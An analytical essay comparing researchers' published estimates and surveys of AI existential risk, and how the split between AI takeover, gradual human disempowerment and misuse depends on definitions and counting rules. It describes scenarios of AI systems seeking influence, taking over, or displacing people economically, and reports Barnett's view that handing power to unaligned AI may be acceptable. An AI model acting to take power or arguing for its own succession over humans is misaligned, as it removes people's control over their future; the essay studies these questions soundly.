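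One obvious objection is that obedient, very capable AI would warn people and help them organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he doesn't claim to know whether it would outweigh the forces pushing the other way. Good advice might not be enough, since people can all see a world war coming and still fail to prevent it, and employees can watch a company grow more bureaucratic without being able to stop it. Governments might also keep the best AI for themselves and give citizens versions that refuse to help with an effective protest. This restricted access seems the stronger reason for doubt, because it would keep the advice from citizens. Coordination sometimes fails even when people see the problem, but better advice should make it fail less often.

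Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of total influence shrinks though they may still be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. The future Barnett described in 2023 is an extreme case of relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. Whether absolute disempowerment would follow depends largely on what people could live on once machines did almost everything better.

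### Comparative advantage and a living wage

One writer sorted the common stories of AI doom into seven pathways and completely dismissed economic displacement, in which AI outcompetes people for every job until they run out of savings and starve. The writer said this can't happen because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

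Imagine a company that needs contracts reviewed and machine parts inspected:

| | Contracts reviewed in an hour | Parts inspected in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI system is 100 times faster than a person at reviewing contracts but only 25 times faster at inspecting parts. It could review four contracts in the 2.4 minutes it takes to inspect two parts, so the company gains four contract reviews if a person inspects those parts instead. The person spends an hour on the inspections and could have reviewed one contract in that time. Any wage worth more than one contract review and less than four therefore leaves both sides better off.

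The argument is correct, but it doesn't account for how much four contract reviews are worth. If an hour of the AI system's time costs $1, each review costs one cent, and the company won't pay the person more than four cents an hour. Both sides still gain from the trade, but the worker would earn at most 32 cents for an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to buy lunch.

The wage could also be a decent one. If a chip shortage raised the price of the AI system's time to $500 an hour, the same calculation would allow a wage of up to $20. Even four cents would buy much more if automation made food almost free, but automated companies might outbid farmers for land, as Critch expects. Comparative advantage therefore shows that some trade is worthwhile, but the standard of living depends on how scarce AI labour is and how much competition there is for farmland.

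Duvenaud accepts the principle but gives a reason why the trade might not happen. Besides paying the wage, an employer has to train workers, wait for them and correct their mistakes. If this cost five cents an hour in the example, the company would do better to inspect its own parts even if the person worked for nothing. Duvenaud points out that employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do everything a person can for less than the cost of feeding that person.

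The writer on pathways also argued that people, unlike the horses that cars replaced, have a choice, and can refuse to trade with AI if trading would ruin them. This defence works for a community that owns enough fertile land to support itself, provided somebody enforces its property rights. People who rent a flat and own nothing else would have no farm to go back to.

In a 2025 discussion, Barnett expected people to live mainly on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare, charity and help from relatives, with some jobs remaining where customers prefer a human, perhaps in childcare. He thought there would be enough wealth to provide for everyone easily. A critic accepted that wealth might be plentiful but doubted that people would have enough leverage to get a share of it if more than 90% of them depended on welfare or charity. Kulveit and colleagues share this worry. Barnett may be right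 that society could afford to support everyone, but like Critch, he still needs to explain why those in power would keep paying for it.

### What Duvenaud's 70–80% includes

Kulveit and colleagues cite Critch's 50% estimate for industrial dehumanization but give no probability of their own, although they titled the conference version *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Of the paper's six authors, only Duvenaud seems to have published a personal estimate alongside the argument.

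Wiblin asked Duvenaud to divide his probability of a bad outcome between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud answered with a total of 70–80%. He defined doom as a world in 2100 in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are literally dead. This could include a world where someone has forced people to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. Wiblin's summary gives the same figure for the destruction of "much of" what humanity values, which is much milder than "almost everything."

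The total is high because Duvenaud thinks every other species has had to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, and humans would have to be the first exception to avoid doom. By default, he expects competition to replace people with successors that are probably morally alien and care about growth and nothing important. He sees a small chance that competition produces amazing beings with wonderful lives, but he would still almost count that as doom if most of humanity died along the way.

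Wiblin then asked how far the figure would fall if a dynamic future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even though Duvenaud doesn't find it beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to only 5% or 10%. He would still fear a stable ruling power that permanently locked in mostly wrong values.

At the midpoints, his probability of doom is 75% if replacement through competition counts as doom and 7.5% if it does not, with no change in what he expects to happen. Nine tenths of the higher figure therefore depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having. The remaining 7.5 points are for rule by one permanent power. If replacement through competition is classified as structural, the structural share could be as high as 90% on his own values, but close to zero for someone who welcomes the successors.

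The 90% is an upper limit, because Duvenaud doesn't expect the gradual process to finish undisturbed. He thinks people will most likely become somewhat disempowered, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then lose control quickly through a coup or a failure of alignment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, argues that they share the assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Duvenaud's paper explores that case to show that people could lose control even without a fast takeover. His own forecast combines gradual and fast loss of control, which may be why he didn't give the split Wiblin asked for.

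The smaller figure also depends on Duvenaud's belief that no single power will win. He argues that every empire that tried to make its values permanent has failed, and that even the human body, which suppresses abnormal cells, gets cancer. Wiblin had the opposite intuition, expecting either one group to take over completely or the strongest groups to negotiate a division of the universe's resources. If Wiblin is right, the probability of permanent rule by one power should be higher than 5–10%. Duvenaud said he had only just started thinking about this and that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

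Doom Debates' *Top AI Professor Has 85% P(Doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure. The interview with Duvenaud took place in April, some months before he spoke to Wiblin. The 85% appears in the host's title without a definition of doom or a date by which it would happen, so the difference does not show that Duvenaud became more optimistic over the summer.

### Whether successors count as survival

The writer on pathways described gradual replacement as either virtually certain or 0% likely to be doom, depending on whether evolving into another species counts as extinction. In this scenario, people merge with AI or upload their minds to computers until most intelligent beings are no longer human in today's sense. Some biological humans would probably live on in small numbers, as the Amish do today.

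The writer suspected that such differences in method explain why estimates of doom are so far apart, and cited a poll in which answers clustered at the two extremes. A reader pointed out that the poll didn't show two separate camps. The lowest answer, 0–1%, covers everything from one in a hundred to one in a trillion, so many people will choose it whenever opinions vary widely. That criticism of the poll is fair, but Duvenaud's two figures show that one person's estimate can change this much depending on the definition.

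"Virtually certain or 0%" is too stark, because successors could differ in ways that matter. A woman who gradually replaces her failing brain cells with electronic ones and still loves her children has a better claim to have survived than a company's accounting software has to be her descendant. Someone could reasonably count her case as human survival and replacement by the software as extinction, and would then need a probability for each. The writer also ignores consent. Choosing to upload your mind is very different from having to do it because you can no longer afford food.

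By 2025 a critic thought Barnett had gone from calling the gradual scenario very bad to calling it inevitable and good. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than the critic thought, and that the 2023 story was still his best guess at how AI could go wrong. He said he had mistakenly used "disempowerment" for two different things. He considers it bad for AI systems to take power by force, but thinks the result will probably be good, or at least morally neutral, if people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes.

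Barnett gives his moral reasons in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He argues that unaligned AI systems will probably be conscious and share human social and moral concepts. He is happy to give them some control of the future, as he would be with human children who don't share all his values. He considers it largely arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to favour "human values" over "AI values."

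The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because parents can expect their children to be conscious and to care about other people, while researchers disagree about whether AI systems will have these traits. If Barnett is right that they will, many outcomes that Duvenaud counts as doom would be good, but if he is wrong, a peaceful handover could lead to a future in which nobody can enjoy anything.

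A critic asked Barnett about a case much like Critch's, in which AI systems legally buy up farmland until large numbers of people can't feed themselves. Barnett said he would consider it bad if a large fraction of people became destitute and died as a result, whether humans or AI systems caused it, but he didn't expect it to happen. So he agrees with Critch that mass starvation would be bad, but disagrees about how likely it is.

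They could still disagree about a world in which everyone is fed but powerless. In 2023 Barnett said that if people controlled 0.00001% of the universe and survived only because a few AI systems protected them like an endangered species, he would call that disempowerment. He was much less worried about it than about extinction, but said he would rather humanity not be like a pet in a zoo.

Duvenaud expects arguments like Barnett's to contribute to people losing power. He thinks that as AI systems become more sympathetic, it may seem irresponsible to support one "legacy human" with resources that could support millions of virtual beings, and selfish for people to demand special protection. His prediction doesn't make the arguments wrong, but a society that might be persuaded to give up control permanently has a good reason to find out first whether its successors can feel anything.

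## What surveys of researchers show about the split

The people whose estimates appear above chose to publish them, so they may not be typical of the field. Surveys also reach researchers who would never write an essay about their own numbers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report one that asked for a split. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. (Clarke is the researcher who later compared takeover stories with Martin.)

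The answers are best read as a historical baseline. They predate Critch's Production Web story and came more than two years before ChatGPT.

### Five scenarios and "other"

Respondents had to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that happened:

| Option | What happens | Closest path |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Single-system takeover |
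| What failure looks like, Part 2 | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and people die out or lose all influence when those systems fail | Multi-AI takeover |
| What failure looks like, Part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence | Multi-AI takeover or structural failure |
| War | People fight a catastrophic war that developments in AI made possible or made worse | Structural failure or misuse |
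| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI, outside a war of that kind | Misuse or human takeover |
| Other | Anything else | Residual |

Clarke and colleagues later thought that calling the first option "Superintelligence" was probably a mistake, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios.

The survey had no separate option for gradual economic replacement. A respondent who expected it would have had to choose Part 1 or "other," and the results don't show how many did. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time.

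Misuse is also a broad option. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander gives the examples of terrorists who build superweapons, a dictatorship that crushes dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent feudal oligarchy. The billionaires might only be trying to make more money, in which case someone else could call the outcome structural.

### Similar medians and very different opinions

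The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Alexander was surprised that the results were so even. He had expected war and misuse to rank above superintelligence, because people could use AI to destroy the world before the more speculative dangers arrived.

These medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, although the options cover every possibility. That isn't a mistake. Imagine a smaller survey with three respondents and three options:

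| | Takeover | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 30%, because the median doesn't depend on how large the one big answer in each column is. The three medians are identical even though Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about almost everything. They would also be identical if all three people had agreed completely and answered 33% for every scenario. So we can't tell from equal medians whether people think the scenarios are equally likely.

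The real respondents were closer to Ana, Ben and Chloe than the medians suggest. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Almost everyone (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one option, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. For single-system takeover, a quarter of the answers were 5% or less and another quarter were 20% or more.

Clarke and colleagues also measured how far respondents' answers were from the mean. For single-system takeover, the average distance was 13 percentage points. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The actual disagreement was almost half that, which is a lot for people who mostly work on the same problem.

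The means were higher than the medians, at 15–18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other," because a few large answers raised them. They add up to slightly more than the 100% expected when everyone answers every question, perhaps because of rounding or because the survey asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

The most useful figure for the split is respondents' median total for the three scenarios with misaligned AI, which was 50%. This means at least half of the respondents put half or more of the risk on war, misuse and "other." Clarke and colleagues added up each person's three answers and then took the median of the totals, which is the right order for finding what a typical respondent believed. Adding the three separate medians would have given at most 37.5%.

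That 50% is close to takeover's 48% share in Christiano's estimate, but the two don't measure quite the same thing, since the survey's total includes all of Part 1. The survey can't give a single structural share either, because the share depends on how its categories are classified. Using the means, counting Part 1 and war as structural gives roughly a third of the risk, and adding everything under "other" gives well over half. Counting Part 1 as takeover, war as misuse and "other" as unknown gives zero.

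The respondents had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice).

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for single-system takeover. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may find the scenario no less plausible than before, but now think something else will happen first. Takeover's share of the total risk can also fall while its absolute risk stays the same. Someone who once saw a 10% chance of takeover and no other danger would have given takeover 100% of the risk. If she later noticed a separate 10% chance of a catastrophic war, takeover's share would drop to half, though she would still see a 10% chance of takeover.

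### Catastrophes that fit more than one option

To prevent overlap, the survey excluded from Part 1 any future in which "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also happens, and excluded from misuse any war that AI had caused. The first exclusion probably affects the structural share, because Christiano expected a robot takeover to follow soon after the events of Part 1. A respondent who agreed with him might have counted most of those futures under Part 2. Part 1 is the closest of the five scenarios to gradual disempowerment, but it included only cases in which the gradual process never ends in a more obvious takeover.

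Other overlaps remained. For example, the shock that sets off Part 2 might be a war. Strictly, that future belongs to Part 2, because the war option required deliberate human action to be the immediate cause. But a respondent who was thinking about who started the war could easily have chosen the war option. One of the three researchers acknowledged that the scenarios weren't fully mutually exclusive and said readers should treat the results cautiously, as indications of which scenarios people find most plausible.

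The condition was also unclear. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader noticed that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody built an aligned AI capable of preventing it. The researchers had meant to include such cases but hadn't said so in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them.

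Another reader objected to combining harm from too much AI with harm from too little, since the remedies are opposite. The researchers replied that in both cases people could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey was only meant to find out what goes wrong. That purpose is reasonable, but including both kinds of harm makes the survey's total harder to compare with Christiano's or Critch's, because neither of them counts disasters that AI fails to prevent. The researchers' best guess was that most respondents never thought of such disasters. If so, the effect on the five named scenarios was small, but anyone who did think of them may have put them under "other," the option with the highest median.

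### How large the whole risk was

Respondents also estimated the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the median estimate was about 10% overall and about 5% within 50 years, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. If half of that 10% comes from misaligned AI, the absolute risk from those three scenarios is about 5%. This figure is rough because the respondent with the median total may not be the one with the median split.

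Alexander overstated what people in the field said when he summarized them as mostly giving about a 10% chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. The 10% also covers wars, misuse and outcomes that people survive.

A different survey from around the same time casts doubt on even the 10% figure. In it, 44 researchers estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median estimate was 30%. The question left out misuse, so the estimate should have been lower than the total in Clarke and colleagues' survey, but it was three times as high.

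Part of the explanation is that MIRI's staff, who were far more pessimistic than everyone else, made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in that survey and only 1 of 43 in the other. But among respondents who named a different employer, the median was still 26%. Low answers may also have seemed more normal in Clarke and colleagues' survey, which offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. If the choice of respondents and the question format can triple the total risk estimate, they could easily change the split too.

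### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

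The survey didn't divide the attendees' estimates of this probability between takeover and multipolar failure. Shlegeris gave his own estimate of 35% for takeover in the discussion of the results.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One didn't count futures where human preferences, after reflection, still have a major influence, even if people as they are today no longer exist. Another counted only futures where few or no human values survive, so deliberately handing power to a successor species that keeps many of those values would be fine. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

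These readings could change the answers as much as the definition of doom changed Duvenaud's. Some attendees would count the peaceful transfer of power that Barnett hopes for as part of the 25%, while others would consider it a success.

Even a clearer definition wouldn't have produced a split between takeover and multipolar failure. One attendee wrote that competition between companies and countries will lead people to build superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so capable. That scenario has a structural cause but probably ends in a takeover.

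### Wanting more resources for a risk

The organisers did ask, in another question, whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each separate risk. The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

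The question was about the next bit of money or effort, so the answers don't show that these people now consider human takeover the likelier danger. For example, a donor might see a 20% chance of misaligned takeover and a 5% chance of human takeover. If a thousand people already work on the first and twenty work on the second, the next researcher may well do more good on the second, even though the donor thinks it is less likely.

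Some respondents said they had reasoned like this. One answered mainly according to which areas seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spending on the risk of AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies would probably handle it, and more on the risk of authoritarian states, because those agencies might help create them.

The average for misaligned takeover also hides a split between people with different AGI timelines. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The two groups may disagree about the danger, or only about how urgent the work is.

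A critic found the slightly negative score of −0.14 unsurprising because the question was confusing. Some attendees may have wanted to expand everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget, where any increase for human takeover would require cuts elsewhere, and the largest existing programme would be an obvious place to make them. On that reading, the score is compatible with thinking that misaligned takeover is the greatest risk.

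### Who answered

The same critic had a more serious complaint about how attendees were selected. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas, and had put memos by influential members of that group on the reading list. Several of these memos argued for more work on human takeover. The organisers then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of leaders in AI safety. He thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

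One of the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, and that some people answered after reading the memos. But the organiser replied that memos were soon ranked by attendees' votes, and those about risks from aligned AI were popular. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions before, and many had probably completed the survey before reading much, though the organiser admitted not having full data on this. The reply makes it less likely that the memos alone produced the +0.78, but it does little to rule out an effect from who was invited.

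A second critic listed five groups with distinct views that the summit's usual circle doesn't describe well. One group works on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, and the second critic included both critics in it. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. People in the multi-agent group are probably the most likely to expect structural failure, so if few of them attended, answers to even a well-designed question about the split might have understated structural failure's share of the risk.

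### Other surveys from 2025 and 2026

Several newer surveys cover more people or a wider range of expertise, but they either combine the paths to catastrophe or measure something other than how likely each path is.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI causes "the end of humanity" before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the definition included both extinction and a comparable permanent loss of human control. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it was low or that nobody knows enough to estimate it. A single total like this doesn't show how much of the risk comes from takeover and how much from gradual disempowerment.

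The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines catastrophe more narrowly, as an AI-related event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. In its May and June 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The published highlights don't divide these figures between takeover and structural failure. The definition also excludes much of gradual disempowerment, because a slow decline might never kill that many people that quickly.

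The institute asked forecasters what might cause a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. These answers are closer to a breakdown by cause, but there is no good reason to assume that existential catastrophes would have the same causes in the same proportions.

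*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides AI risk much more finely, into 24 kinds. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

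Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, so they can't be shares of one total. Several of the catastrophes could happen together, and a single event could belong to several categories. The threshold for a catastrophe is also far below the existential level. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would be enough. The "dangerous capabilities" category, at 21.5%, includes both misalignment and weapons development, so it mixes takeover with misuse.

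Other surveys ask which danger worries people most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) dates the survey to summer 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the work of sorting the written answers, says that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Malicious use was the top worry for 11%, misuse for 10% and jobs for 7%. These answers show the priorities of AI researchers in general. A researcher could think takeover is the most likely existential catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening.

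Some experts reject the focus on takeover for reasons close to Critch's. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent named the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly, such as rising inequality. This answer comes from a selection of responses, so it doesn't show how common the view is.

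The closest thing to a recent split is a survey that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. It asked 103 AI researchers to name the biggest risk of the next ten years, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

| Biggest risk | Share of respondents | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by people | 37.9% | 39 |
| Structural effects, such as concentrated power, economic disruption and weaker institutions | 28.2% | 29 |
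| Misaligned AI systems | 20.4% | 21 |

The 28.2% is the share of respondents who chose structural effects as the largest risk, not the share of risk they assigned to structural effects. If every respondent had put 40% of the risk on misuse, 35% on structural effects and 25% on misalignment, all 103 would have chosen misuse, leaving the other two at zero. The question also wasn't limited to existential catastrophe, and structural effects include recoverable economic disruption. Structural effects led misalignment by only about eight people, too few to show which of the two AI researchers as a whole consider worse.

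Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, again without dividing that risk by path. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only a fifth named misalignment as the biggest risk, so at least four in ten took the danger from self-improving AI seriously but ranked something else first.

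## How counting rules change the structural share

No recent survey divides the risk between takeover and multipolar failure, so any comparison must rely on individual researchers' published estimates. A blank cell in this table means the researcher gave no figure.

| Estimate | Outcome counted | Time window | Takeover | Structural | Misuse | Unsorted or residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
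| Christiano, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years from powerful AI | 22% | | | 24% | 46% |
| Reply to Christiano's 2023 post | "Doom" | | 24% | | 7% | 33%, perhaps partly harmless | 31% without the residual |
| Barnett, 2023 | Sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone | | Single digits | | | | |
| Critch, October 2024 | Extinction | To about 2050 | 35% | 50% | | | 85% |
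| Duvenaud, 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values | By 2100 | | | | | 70–80% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | 35% | | | | |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Some form of AI takeover | By 2040 | 35–40% | | | | |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% | | | | |

Only Critch gives a structural figure. Any structural share quoted for Christiano or Duvenaud is someone else's calculation, and it depends on how that person sorted outcomes that Christiano or Duvenaud left unsorted.

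Averaging the columns would also be a mistake. Critch, Shlegeris and Greenblatt all give figures of about 35%, but Critch's is for extinction, while the other two are for a takeover that many people might survive.

The structural share sometimes depends on how one word is read. In an essay on AI risk, one writer puts 2.6% on misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and maybe 8% on AI being "used" to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If "used" implies intent to harm, the 8% is misuse and the structural share is zero. If it also covers companies that cause these outcomes by accident while using AI to compete, the structural share could be as high as 8 ÷ 10.6, or about 75%.

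### Recounting Christiano's 46%

Christiano's 2023 estimate is the best one to test counting rules on because he published its parts. Each row below uses the same beliefs about the future.

| What counts as structural | Calculation | Structural share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except takeover | 24 ÷ 46 | 52% |
| Everything except takeover, war and terrorism | 15 ÷ 46 | 33% |
| Everything except takeover by AI that humans build | 31 ÷ 46 | 67% |
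| Mass death without a takeover, out of all mass death | 9 ÷ 20 | 45% |

The 52% figure is the easiest to calculate, but it counts terrorist attacks as structural, which hardly anyone would defend. Removing all 9 points for mass death outside a takeover fixes that, but it also excludes wars that grow out of an arms race neither side wanted. If such wars made up a third of the 9 points, counting them would make the structural share 18 ÷ 46, or 39%.

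Moving the 7 points for takeover by AI that other AI systems build into the structural share raises it to 67%. Someone who classifies futures by their earliest cause could justify this by blaming the competition that led companies to let AI design its own successors. But Christiano doesn't say that competition causes these takeovers, and a careless monopolist could make the same mistake, so 67% is an upper limit. Anyone who classifies futures by who rules at the end would still count them as takeover.

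Counting only mass death changes both the outcome and the category being measured. The resulting 45% covers only deaths from causes such as war and terrorism. It does not overlap with the 33%, which covers only mistakes such as permanent dystopia and unwise commitments, although the two figures are fairly close.

On the count most generous to structural failure, Christiano's structural share is higher than Critch's 59%. But Critch gives structural failure a 50% probability, while Christiano gives it at most 31%. We therefore can't tell whether a researcher expects structural failure to happen just from knowing that it makes up most of the risk they see.

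The time window also affects the structural share, especially for Critch, who expects loss of control to kill people sooner than industrial dehumanization would. If we count only cases where AI has killed everyone by 2040, his dates give 28 to 35 percentage points for loss of control and at most 10 for industrial dehumanization, because he expects the last deaths in the other 40 points to occur between 2040 and 2050. The structural share is then at most 10 ÷ 38, or about 26%. If we count cases where extinction has become unavoidable by 2040, the share is between 40 ÷ 75 and 50 ÷ 78, or 53–64%.

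### When misuse includes structural failure

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses "misuse" much more broadly, to mean any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions about AI rather than by AI systems acting against their operators. This covers wars, permanent totalitarian rule and "decay," in which structural failures leave civilization too fragile to survive. For example, automated infrastructure might collapse in a chain reaction, or misinformation might leave people unable to agree on basic facts. Martin's definition also includes futures that don't look dystopian but are far worse than they could have been.

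By this definition, structural failure is a kind of misuse. All 24 of Christiano's percentage points outside takeover would count as misuse, and so would most or all of Critch's 50, because industrial dehumanization can happen with obedient AI. Critch's estimate could then become 59% misuse with no separate structural risk. The definition is reasonable, since people do decide to automate their companies, but it groups harm that someone wants with harm that nobody wants. The two need different remedies, because arresting people can stop terrorism but not a price war.

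Martin's categories also divide Christiano's 9 points in an unexpected way. If people die out because someone used AI-enabled weapons outside a war, Martin classifies the catastrophe as decay. A terrorist's engineered virus would therefore be in the same category as collapsing infrastructure and mass unemployment, though most people would call it a clear case of misuse.

The same difference affects the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, where the "misuse" option had a median of only about 10%. Martin adds the medians for war, misuse and "other" and puts around 40% of the probability on catastrophes outside takeover. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, and the typical respondent put about half the risk outside takeover. On either figure, Martin's misuse category is at least four times as large as the survey's.

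Martin also read respondents' descriptions of their "other" scenarios. Some described automated infrastructure becoming fragile, values and institutions slowly eroding, or AI running bureaucracies without human oversight. These descriptions are a good reason to count part of the "other" probability as structural, but not all of it, because some respondents described a bad social order that was too stable for anyone to change.

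### Which danger comes first

Critch counts a future as industrial dehumanization only if people have escaped an early loss of control. His structural figure therefore depends on his takeover figure. Let *p* be the probability of takeover and *q* the probability of structural catastrophe among the futures that escape it. Then

structural probability = (1 − *p*) × *q*

structural share = (1 − *p*) × *q* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

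Critch's figures imply a *q* of about 77%. Keeping that and changing only *p* gives very different shares:

| Takeover (*p*) | Structural probability | Total | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| 35% (Critch) | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| 90% | 8% | 98% | 8% |

The person in the last row has just as little faith in institutions as Critch does. She gives structural failure a small share because she expects AI systems to take over before institutions have time to fail. Similarly, few people die of cancer in a country where infections kill most people before they turn fifty, but that doesn't mean the population is resistant to cancer.

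If a researcher puts the chance of takeover at 90%, her structural share would be only 10% even if she were certain that institutions would fail after takeover was avoided. So Yudkowsky's estimate of above 90% doesn't show that he trusts companies and governments to manage an automated economy.

More generally, structural failure is the larger part of the risk only when *q* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). If the takeover risk *p* is 10%, *q* must be above about 11%. If *p* is 35%, *q* must be above about 54%, and if *p* is 50% or more, no value of *q* is high enough.

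This is why someone can be fairly optimistic and still think most of the risk is structural. A reader of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* agreed with Critch that early loss of control doesn't clearly account for more of the risk than a slower multipolar failure. The reader gave lower probabilities than Critch did and thought overseeing the first powerful systems might be technically easy. In a separate online discussion, a participant put the probability of doom at about 20–30%. They expected that, by default, people would align individual systems well enough to prevent a single-system takeover, and thought most of the risk came from complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer depends on people.

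If that participant's total was 25%, including 10 points for takeover, the structural share would be 15 ÷ 25, or 60%, almost the same as Critch's. But *q* would be 15 ÷ 90, or about 17%, compared with his 77%.

Critch and Christiano differ in a similar way. If all of Christiano's 24 other points count as structural, his *q* is 24 ÷ 78, or about 31%. His structural share of 52% is close to Critch's 59%, but Critch's estimate of the chance that a world that avoids takeover is ruined in some other way is two and a half times Christiano's. The real gap is probably wider, because Critch counts only extinction while Christiano includes disasters that people survive. *q* is a much better guide than the share to how much someone trusts institutions, and it would help if more researchers published it.

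One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes takeover comes first, which fits Critch's dates better than Christiano's later takeovers. If industrial dehumanization came first and the two dangers were independent, structural failure would account for the full 77% and takeover for 35% of the remaining 23%, or about 8%. The total would still be 85%, but the structural share would rise to about 90%.

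The table also keeps *q* fixed while *p* changes, though the two are probably connected. A society careful enough to avoid a likely takeover might also be better at regulating its economy. But if people avoid takeover because obedient AI turns out to be easy to build, companies might automate faster. The three shares show how much the order of counting can matter, but they don't predict what Critch would say if he changed his mind about takeover.

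### What day-to-day changes do

By his own account, Christiano's total drifts between 33% and 66% from day to day. If takeover stays at 22%, the rest of the risk moves from a third of the total to two thirds. This is a simplification, because Christiano didn't say which parts move, and other assumptions give quite different results:

| What changes | Non-takeover share when the total is 33% | When it is 46% | When it is 66% |
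|---|---|---|---|
| Only the risk outside takeover | 33% | 52% | 67% |
| Only takeover | 73% | 52% | 36% |
| Both, in proportion | 52% | 52% | 52% |

When his total goes up, the non-takeover share could rise, fall or stay the same. Most likely the takeover and non-takeover parts both change, but not exactly in proportion.

A researcher could deal with this by giving a range for each part. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a website that lets people do so, built by nine people at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The site can combine ranges in two ways. One treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. The other treats them as the 10th and 90th percentiles and draws random values many times.

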